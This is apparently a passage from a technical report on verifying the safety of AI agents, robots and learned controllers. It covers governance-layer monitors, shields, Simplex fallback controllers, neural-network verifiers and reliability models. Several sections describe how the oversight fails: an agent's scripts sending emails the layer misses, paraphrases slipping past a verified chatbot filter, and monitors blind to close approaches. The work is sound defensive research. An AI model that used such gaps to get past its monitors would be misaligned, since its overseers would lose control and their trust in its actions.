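The email monitor relies on labels that identify restricted data, and these labels may come from a classifier that makes mistakes. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation without assuming that such mistakes are independent.

A simpler approach applies a threshold to the probability of each fact, which discards information. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of mentioning a confidential client and another a 25% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the layer treats both as harmless, although the chance that at least one mentions the client could be as high as 70%.

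In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The merged file is sensitive if A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

| | Any dependence allowed | Independence assumed |
|---|---|---|
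| A is sensitive and redaction fails | At most 10% | 90% × 10% = 9% |
| The merged file is sensitive | At most 10% + 20% = 30% | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% |

A layer that blocks sharing at a risk of 30% would stop the transfer if it used the first column and allow it if it used the second. The difference can be much larger. If the agent ran the same redaction tool twice, assuming independence would give a 1% chance that both passes fail. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true figure could be 10%.

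A program finds the exact bound by considering every combination of true and false facts and searching for the probabilities that make a leak most likely while matching what is known. The number of combinations doubles with each fact, so 40 facts give more than a trillion. The faster method tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Its checks accept the numbers from every real probability distribution, along with some that no distribution could produce, so the maximum it finds can't be lower than the exact bound. If that maximum is below the blocking threshold, the true risk is too.

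This proof depends on the input probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest testing a tool and using the upper confidence limit on its failure rate. For example, no failures in 100 independent tests gives a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. Because that limit could still be wrong, so could the final bound. They also assume that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often, and that engineers know how each tool passes on sensitive data. The second assumption is hard to meet for agents that write and run their own scripts.

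The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark, adding a final step that shared the output, and on 377 agent runs from ATBench. They generated the input probabilities at random and excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact bound was too slow to compute for those. They counted an action as unsafe if its exact bound exceeded the blocking threshold, which is 50% in the results below.

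| Method | Shell commands: unsafe actions blocked | Shell commands: blocks that were justified | ATBench: unsafe actions blocked | ATBench: blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier method that allows dependence | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Random sampling that assumes independence | 70.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| A threshold on each fact | 70.2% | 100% | 95.0% | 100% |

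The new method rarely blocked other actions, which is more informative than its blocking every unsafe one, since the proof already implies that. On these two benchmarks, at least 98.3% of its blocks were justified at each of three thresholds. It took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 to 7 seconds for Praline. The other methods missed actions whose risk could have exceeded 50%, but this doesn't mean that 30% of leaks got through.

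Assuming independence can also make a layer too strict. In a version of the shell tasks where the sensitivities of all input files were positively correlated, only 61% of the blocks from random sampling were justified at a 20% threshold, compared with 98% for the new method.

The main weakness is that the upper bound can become too loose on long runs. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper bound on the chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, but the actual chance would be 64% if the files were independent. A layer using the bound would block the transfer. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% in this way unless engineers know something about how the facts are related.

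### Shields that look ahead

Blocking an agent's email leaves its situation unchanged, but a moving robot may already be unable to stop by the time the governance layer blocks its next action. A shield therefore permits only actions after which the system can still stay safe, whatever happens next. If the learned component proposes any other action, the shield replaces that action with a permitted one. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how engineers can generate shields automatically from rules written in temporal logic.

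A delivery cart is rolling along a corridor towards a staircase. At each step, it can raise its speed by one cell per step, lower it by one or keep it the same, and it then moves at the new speed. A cart moving at speed *s* needs *s*(*s* − 1)/2 more cells to stop. Suppose the cart has five free cells ahead and a speed of 2.

| Proposed action | New speed | Free cells after the move | Cells needed to stop | Shield's decision |
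|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 3 | 2 | 3 | Block |
| Hold | 2 | 3 | 1 | Permit |
| Slow down | 1 | 4 | 0 | Permit |

A check that looked only one step ahead would let the cart speed up because it would still be two cells from the stairs, but the cart could then no longer stop in time. If the cart has enough room to stop and slows down, it will still have enough room after the move, so the shield always has at least one action to permit. If the cart starts with enough room, it will never reach the stairs, however badly the learned component drives, even during training.

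The guarantee holds only if the speed and distance readings are accurate and the model includes everything the environment might do. If a wet floor can carry the cart an extra cell, the model must include this, and the shield will then require more room. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for such a model the method's main downside but argues that it is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the surroundings. In most of the paper's experiments, shielding also improved learning performance.

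### Switching to a verified controller

In the Simplex architecture, the fallback is a complete second controller, called the baseline controller. A decision module lets the learned controller run the system until it is close to a state from which the baseline controller could no longer keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the baseline controller keeps the system recoverable at all later times. All recoverable states satisfy the safety limits.

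The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while the system is still in a state from which that controller can recover. Suppose the baseline controller can recover a taxiing aircraft from anywhere within 4 metres of the centreline, the aircraft can drift sideways at up to 2 metres per second, and the module checks its position ten times a second. The aircraft can drift 0.2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch when the aircraft is 3.8 metres from the centreline.

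If the system starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that this guarantee holds only if the baseline controller and the decision module both execute correctly, so a crash in either would void it. Engineers also need an accurate model of the vehicle to calculate the recoverable states.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its baseline controller is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up, which is much simpler to analyse than everything a pilot or learned controller might do. The paper describes two schools of thought. One requires extensive verification of the baseline controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while the other does not assume that the baseline controller is safe.

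Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) follow the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They replace the advance proof of the baseline controller with checks during the run, and prove that the resulting architecture is safe. Engineers can therefore use a neural network as the baseline controller too. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

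Switching also reduces the learned controller's availability. In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it during operation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses the unnecessary switches that occur when engineers can certify only a small part of the recoverable set. Its system calculates the safe region at runtime to suit the situation, and can choose between several baseline controllers. The system kept a mobile robot safe in tests with injected faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was driving.

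### Two propositions about robots

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* states two propositions about a governance layer for robots that act on an agent's requests. The first is that every request that reaches the robot has passed an admission check and a policy check. The proof assumes that the only route to the robot runs through both checks, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Showing that a real robot has no other route is the hard part.

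The proposition guarantees that the checks run, but not that their decisions are right. In 1,000 simulated trials, no request bypassed the checks, yet 17 of 507 unauthorised actions got through. According to the paper, most of these were unauthorised because of their context, such as the use of a registered skill in an environment where the rules forbid it.

The second proposition concerns violations that begin after an action has started, such as excessive force. It states that the share of these violations a monitor detects equals its sensitivity averaged across environments, weighted by how often the robot works in each one. The proof assumes that the monitor has one chance to detect each violation and that detections are independent. If a violation lasts longer, the monitor gets more chances, so according to the paper the actual rate should be at least as high as predicted.

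In the main experiment, four equally common environments had sensitivities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the predicted detection rate was 60%. The observed rate was 61.3%. The researchers then gave every environment the same sensitivity and varied that value. The simulated monitor ignores people close to the robot unless the sensitivity exceeds 0.7, and the third column below adjusts the prediction for this. Incidents involving people close to the robot make up a sixth of the violations.

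| Sensitivity | Predicted detection | Prediction with close approaches ignored up to 0.7 | Observed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 33.3% | 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 41.7% | 39.6% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The paper presents this sweep as confirming the proposition, but the observed rate is below the prediction at every setting shown. The ignored incidents explain most of the gap at the lower settings. The close match in the main experiment is less reassuring because the monitor detected 76% of failed task outcomes but only 25% of close approaches to people, where the risk of injury may be greatest. The experiments were simulated, and a random draw at the chosen sensitivity determined whether the monitor detected each violation, so the results test the formula and the program but not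 how well real sensors would detect a person.

### A grip that the hardware could not deliver

The hardware limits affected two of the debris-catching arm's 20 requirements, a grip force of 180 newtons and a pull of 0.3 to 0.5 metres after the grasp. The arm met both in simulation, but the monitors reported violations of both on the physical testbed.

In their grasping study, Farrell and colleagues changed the requirements to a force of 100 to 180 newtons and a pull of at least 0.2 metres. They did this because the gripper could not always reach its maximum force of 180 newtons, and the arm's built-in safety mode stopped the pull early. They chose the force range through experiments. Without such evidence, relaxing a rule until the system passes would make the monitor's verdict meaningless.

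The team also deliberately reduced the grip to 40 newtons. The target slipped out during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both flagged the fault. However, the monitors ran on recorded logs, so they could not have stopped the arm. The test shows that the rules can detect this fault, but a governance layer would also have to detect it early enough to respond.

Some requirements held only because of how the researchers set up the test. One was that the target must be motionless before contact, which held because the researchers gave it no initial motion. In orbit, the system would need a way to check this. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes the monitors as a way to bridge the gap between the models and reality. In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues also conclude from this case that modular design makes a robot easier to verify after it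 is built.

### What the proofs leave out

Engineers are seldom certain that all of a proof's assumptions hold, and a two-channel reliability bound is one way to turn that doubt into a failure probability.

**Wrong or missing rules.** The email monitor's rule covers only email. If the agent can also post to a public web page or share a folder with a customer, restricted data can leave while the proof remains valid. The company could extend the rule to every action that sends data outside the company, but someone would still have to list those actions and update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool. The monitor would also let through a contract that should be restricted if nobody had labelled it.

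**False readings.** Suppose the cart's sensor reports three free cells when there are only two. At a speed of 2, the shield lets the cart hold its speed, and the cart can then no longer stop before the stairs. If engineers know that the sensor is never wrong by more than one cell, they can restore the guarantee by subtracting a cell from every reading, though the cart will drive more slowly. But if a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the error limit is a claim about a learned component, and the proof was supposed to avoid relying on such claims.

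Running code can bypass the governance layer. Even when the layer intercepts the command that starts a script, it may treat the script as one action and miss the emails the script sends. Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting code execution or confining it to a sandbox, an isolated environment that could expose each system call to the layer. They also argue that if the layer goes down, the system should block all actions by default. This works for refunds but may be dangerous for a moving vehicle.

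Some properties are impossible for any monitor to decide, such as "every customer eventually receives a reply". A finite run can't prove a violation, because an open request may still get a reply, and it can't prove compliance, because another request may arrive even after the agent has answered all the earlier ones. A deadline solves part of the problem, because a 48-hour rule is definitely broken once a request has gone 48 hours without a reply.

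Other properties depend on a comparison between runs. An email reveals restricted data if the agent would have written something different had the data been different, but a single run contains only one version of the data. The email rule avoids this comparison by blocking every external email after a restricted read, including harmless ones. A single run also can't show whether the refund agent treats customers of different nationalities alike. An auditor would have to submit requests that differ only in the customer's nationality and compare the results.

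## Proofs about the learned component and its control loop

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every input in a stated set gives an acceptable output. A successful proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. The proof could also establish assumptions that a shield relies on, such as a limit on the error of a distance estimate. If the verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

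### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. It has one hidden layer with two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and one output, *y*. Each neuron combines its inputs and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose *y* must never fall below −0.3. Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value, one layer at a time. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 0 and 2, so *h*₁ is too. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 1, so *h*₂ is between 0 and 1. Subtracting the upper bound on *h*₂ from the lower bound on *h*₁ gives a lower bound of −1 on *y*. This is below −0.3, so the method can't prove the requirement.

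No input gives −1, because that would require *h*₁ to be 0, which needs *x*₁ = 0, and *h*₂ to be 1, which needs *x*₁ = 1. The intervals are loose because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same *x*₁. The output *y* equals 2*x*₂ when *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ otherwise, so it is never negative.

Splitting the range of *x*₁ tightens the bounds, because *x*₁ can then vary less within each piece.

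| Range of *x*₁ | Bounds on *h*₁ | Bounds on *h*₂ | Bounds on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 |

Splitting into two pieces raises the lower bound to −0.5, and splitting into four raises it to −0.25, which proves the requirement. Bounding each piece and splitting the ones that remain undecided is called branch and bound.

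Splitting inputs works well when there are only a few inputs. A small colour image has 3,072, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3,072 pieces. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. In the example, the total for *h*₁ is never negative, so only *h*₂ needs splitting, into a case where it is zero and a case where it is positive. The network is linear in each case, and the two cases together give the exact range of *y*, from 0 to 2. But the number of cases can double with every neuron that needs splitting, so 300 neurons could require up to 2^300 cases (about 2 × 10^90).

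Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Many tools bound each neuron with a linear formula instead of two fixed numbers. Here *h*₂ is never more than (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2, so *y* is at least (*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 1)/2, which is never below −0.5. One pass with formulas therefore gives as tight a bound as intervals with two pieces. Other tools use zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as all the points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several fixed directions. Neurons that depend on the same input share a direction, so the tool doesn't treat them as independent.

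### From ACAS Xu to millions of parameters

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have been a standard verification test since researchers introduced Reluplex in 2017. Reluplex extended the simplex method, an algorithm for linear problems, to handle ReLU neurons, and split a neuron into cases only when necessary. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Checking ten properties, some of them on every network, takes 186 queries. In the original experiments, queries took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.

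Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools now settle all 186 cases, with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The tools proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so some of the networks violate some of the properties.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 queries in the competition's main track. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Its results on five of the 24 benchmarks show how much they vary in difficulty.

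| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Suitable advice over a range of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
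| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same sign after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGG-16 query and left more than a third of the transformer queries unresolved. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and some VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change. The TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks also exclude queries that a simple method could prove, so the success rate on ordinary images could be higher.

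Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this often makes it less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one such network classified 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. When the limit was 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35%.

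Verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while no other tool reported more than 123. This result is weak evidence of a breakthrough, because the designers had removed most queries with a known counterexample, so a false "proved" would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check. That would also help people trust verifiers written by AI, such as the runner-up, Vibecheck, which two people built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

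Rounding is another weak point because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds every result. An output very close to the limit can fall on either side of it, depending on the hardware and the order of the calculations.

### What a proof around one image leaves out

Most of the proofs about systems that take images as input concern robustness to small changes in sample images. Bloomfield and colleagues could not connect this property to any safety claim about vehicles.

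One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether networks that recognise indoor objects keep the same label when a robot's camera moves slightly. The winner proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 queries and that it can change in six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second moves more than 3,000 times that far between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera, so the proof for one frame doesn't cover the next.

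The ACAS Xu properties are closer to safety requirements because they cover whole ranges of aircraft states, but each one concerns a single piece of advice. A network could give acceptable advice in every state and still cause a collision by switching between "climb" and "descend" every second. To rule that out, a verifier has to track the aircraft's motion as it responds to successive advice.

### Following the network and the vehicle together

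Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state a system could reach. For a vehicle with a neural-network controller, it starts from a set of initial states and bounds the commands the network could give. It then bounds the states those commands could put the vehicle in, up to and including the next update, and repeats the process from there. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for the period analysed.

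The main difficulty is that errors in the bounds accumulate. Suppose a vehicle is within 1 metre of a line, and the controller halves the distance at each update. Plain interval arithmetic puts the position between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, but ignores the fact that the correction depends on the position. It therefore puts the new position anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten updates the bound is 58 metres, although the vehicle is within a millimetre of the line.

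Closed-loop tools are designed to keep that connection. Verisig, an early one, rewrote the network as a dynamical system so that a single reachability tool could analyze both the network and the vehicle. A newer tool, CROWN-Reach, extends the α,β-CROWN verifier to control loops and bounds the network's commands with linear functions of the vehicle's state. It combines these bounds with Taylor models, which describe the vehicle's motion as a polynomial plus an error interval. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four current tools and 12 shared benchmarks. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) noted speed-ups of up to ten times among returning participants.

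In the cruise-control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration, updating it every 0.1 seconds. The car starts at about 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. At the starting speed, this minimum gap is about 52 metres.

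A proof of this requirement would cover every starting position and speed in the stated ranges, but it would show little about braking, because a car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds. That car would break the requirement between 6 and 7 seconds, after the period covered by the proof. A longer period would test the controller harder, but the bounds would also loosen over more updates.

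VerticalCAS, another benchmark, is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu. It has nine small networks, one for each piece of advice the pilot could have received last. Every second, the network for the previous advice uses the altitude difference, the climb rate and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated to choose the next advice. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

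The pilot's choices make the analysis harder. When the advice is "clear of conflict", the benchmark allows three vertical accelerations, so there are 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences over ten seconds of that advice. If the possible states lead to two different pieces of advice, the tool also has to follow both. The proof would not cover a pilot who ignored the advice or responded in a way the model excludes.

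The vehicle model also has to match the real system. One of the four tools, immrax, supports only controllers that update continuously, so its results for the cruise-control benchmark apply to a slightly different system from a car that holds each command for 0.1 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues still regard reasoning about networks inside physical systems as a key challenge, since most verification work treats the network in isolation.

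### What the controller needs from the camera

In these benchmarks, the controller receives the vehicle's true position and speed. If it relied on a camera instead, the analysis would also have to predict every image the vehicle could see. A perception contract removes that need, because the proof about the controller then depends only on how accurate the estimates of position and speed are.

TaxiNet, a common test case for such methods, is a network that uses a camera image to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A simplified version shows how engineers can derive a contract. Suppose that once a second the controller moves the aircraft sideways by half the estimated distance to the centreline, and wind can push it up to 1 metre either way. If the true offset is *p*, the estimate is *q* and the push is *d*, the next offset is *p* − *q*/2 + *d*. To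 keep the aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline, the limit that Sharifi and colleagues used, *q* must be between 2*p* − 8 and 2*p* + 8.

| True offset to the right | Estimates that keep the aircraft within 5 metres |
|---|---|
| 0 metres | 8 metres left to 8 metres right |
| 2.5 metres | 3 metres left to 13 metres right |
| 5 metres | 2 to 18 metres right |

On the centreline, an error of 7 metres is harmless because the aircraft has room to spare. At 5 metres out, underestimating the offset by 4 metres could take it over the limit, while overestimating it by 12 metres would not. A simpler contract, which requires every estimate to be within 3 metres of the true value, meets every bound in the table. If the aircraft starts within 5 metres of the centreline and the contract always holds, it stays within 5 metres indefinitely. The proof requires no images or knowledge of how the network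 works.

Engineers then have to show that the network meets the contract, which does require images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and angle, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator and the taxiing controller together form a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

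Ladner and colleagues included a version of this network, with 203,000 parameters, in their competition. Each of the 60 queries was a claim that the steering command stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula across a small region of positions and angles. Nine tools proved the same 59 queries and refuted the other one. Where the margin holds, engineers can analyse the formula and its margin in place of the camera and the network. In the region where the query was refuted, they would need a wider margin, which the rest of the control loop would have to tolerate.

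However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces worn markings or a wet runway, the proofs don't apply to those conditions. Two numbers are also unlikely to capture everything that can change at an airport. Someone has to judge statistically how well the generated images match real ones.

### An underwater vehicle that follows a pipe

The Assured Autonomy programme, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, combined several of these methods on an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables. Farrell and colleagues describe it as a low-cost BlueROV that has to follow the pipe and avoid obstacles. It senses its surroundings with sonar and has no satellite navigation and limited communication. Ocean currents push it in ways engineers can only partly predict.

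The team verified parts of the control loop and the neural networks that label the regions of each sonar image, and used simulations to check their model of the vehicle. To allow for currents, they ran reachability analysis during the mission, recalculating where the vehicle could go. For example, if a current of unknown direction can reach 0.5 metres per second and the vehicle updates its position every 2 seconds, the analysis has to allow for 1 metre of drift in any direction. A proof completed before the dive would have to assume the strongest current the vehicle might meet, which could rule out inspecting the pipe at close range.

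The proofs covered only part of the mission. The designers divided its goals into smaller claims about matters such as fault handling, battery management and changes of plan, and supported these with other evidence and runtime monitors. The case is a useful example of how verified networks can fit into a larger argument, but someone still has to show that the separate claims together imply that the mission is safe.

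### Attempts on language models

A proof about every prompt has to cover an enormous number of inputs. Models read text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier with no access to a model's internals would, in the worst case, have to try them all.

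One proposal is to convert the model into a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of machine with established methods of analysis. The conversion handles a single-layer transformer and starts by building a table of the model's outputs for every pair of short text fragments. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and fragments of up to two tokens, that table would have about 6 × 10^18 entries, so the method is far from practical for a commercial model.

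Other researchers start from one prompt and vary it slightly. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 model whose small version has 124 million parameters. They asked whether an attention head, a part of the model that weighs the tokens it has read, would keep giving the most weight to the same token after small changes to the input. They could certify this in more than 40% of cases in the model's second layer. The changes to the numbers that represent each token were only 3% to 7% of the size needed to reach the nearest different token, so the certificates cover no other prompt that a user could type. They also concern a step inside the model, not its reply. They fall short of a full proof because they rely on a sampling-based estimate, with a safety factor added, of the error from treating the network as nearly linear.

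Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used sets large enough to include real paraphrases, but checked one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases, so no verifier could prove that the token stays the same in those cases. An unchanged next token may also be the wrong property to prove, since two replies can begin with different words and be equally safe.

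Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, address harmful replies more directly. For a fixed prompt, they search for harmful replies and add up the exact probabilities the model assigns to them. If they find two separate replies with probabilities of 0.02% and 0.01%, the chance of harm is certainly at least 0.03%. This lower limit can prove that a model is too dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires an upper limit, which they estimate by random sampling. With no harmful replies in 1,000 samples, their formula gives an upper limit of about 0.5% at 99% confidence. Both limits apply to one prompt and depend on a classifier or a person to decide which replies are harmful.

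An agent would also need a closed-loop proof, since its actions affect what it reads next. Engineers can write equations for how the aircraft in the benchmarks respond, but no comparable model exists of how customers, websites and other software respond to an agent. Most of what people want from an agent has no formal definition, so it cannot be stated as a property to prove.

Small language filters are easier to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example to detect when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a box that contains the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. The winning verifier proved that the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found a counterexample in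 the other 662. Some counterexamples may be combinations of numbers that no sentence produces. The proof does not cover the language model, so a new paraphrase could fall outside the box and get past a verified filter.

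## Probability models of the component and the layer together

To predict how often a governed system will fail, an evaluator has to combine the failure probabilities of the learned component and the governance layer. Multiplying them usually gives too low a figure, and a probability model can show by how much.

### Hard cases are hard for both

In the earlier example, a component and a monitor each fail on 1% of demands, and multiplying these rates gives 1 system failure in 10,000 demands. Suppose that a tenth of the demands are hard and that both parts do much worse on those.

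| Demands | Share of use | Each part fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Hard | 10% | 9.1% | 0.83% |
| All | 100% | 1% | 0.083% |

The system fails about eight times as often as multiplying the overall failure rates of the component and the monitor would predict, even though the two fail independently within each kind of demand. When the component fails, the demand is probably a hard one, so the monitor is more likely to fail too.

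*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula from earlier work. If *p*A and *p*B are the two parts' probabilities of failure on demand, both parts fail with probability *p*A × *p*B + Cov(*θ*A, *θ*B), where *θ* is a part's chance of failing on a particular demand. The covariance measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. In the table, the covariance is 0.073%, which is most of the probability that both parts fail.

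The covariance could be negative if each part worked well in the conditions where the other was likely to fail. For example, a radar might work well in fog that obscures a camera's view. But Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, know of no way to claim negative covariance with high confidence for a particular system.

The best-known evidence on whether software versions fail independently comes from the 1980s, when some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining their outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 typical inputs before the main test of one million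 inputs, which followed a realistic operational profile. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Hardware engineers had reason to expect redundancy to improve reliability, because two copies of a part usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not apply to software, because software failures come from design faults.

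A second version can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby note that diversity brought considerable benefits on average in Knight and Leveson's work, and that Airbus flight controls with diverse software had flown for years with apparently no critical failure. But it is hard to know how much a particular system gains. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems need. For example, if two parts each fail once in 10,000 demands, showing that they fail together only once in 100 million would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. A test that long would measure the whole system's reliability directly, so there would be no need to multiply the two parts' failure rates.

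Language models have now made extra versions of a program cheap to write, and according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with multiple versions again. Versions written by one model may well misread the specification in the same way, since agents built on the same model often fail together.

### A second part that may be perfect

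Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplying is safe. The case comes from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so its probability of failure on demand was required to be at most 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults at all.

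Call the complex system A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. Let *p*A be the chance that A fails on a random demand, and let *q* be the chance that B is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
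3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and is the same on every demand. Knowing about it does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, which is still *p*A.
4. The chance of system failure is therefore at most *p*A × *q*.

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. If B were instead known to fail on 1 demand in 100, every failure of A might coincide with one of B's, and the only safe bound would be 1 in 1,000.

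The 1 in 100,000 figure is an average over designs that B might turn out to have. A perfect B never lets the system fail, while an imperfect one could let it fail once in 1,000 demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn against treating this average as a steady failure rate. Doing so gives a 9.5% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 demands. The correct bound is about 1%, the probability that B is imperfect, because the system can fail only if B is imperfect.

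Evidence for a small *q* includes a formal specification, a proof that the implementation meets it, and tests that found no failures. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible. A proof doesn't guarantee that B is perfect, because the specification may be wrong. If testing or analysis finds a fault in B, the claim of perfection no longer holds and engineers have to replace the whole channel.

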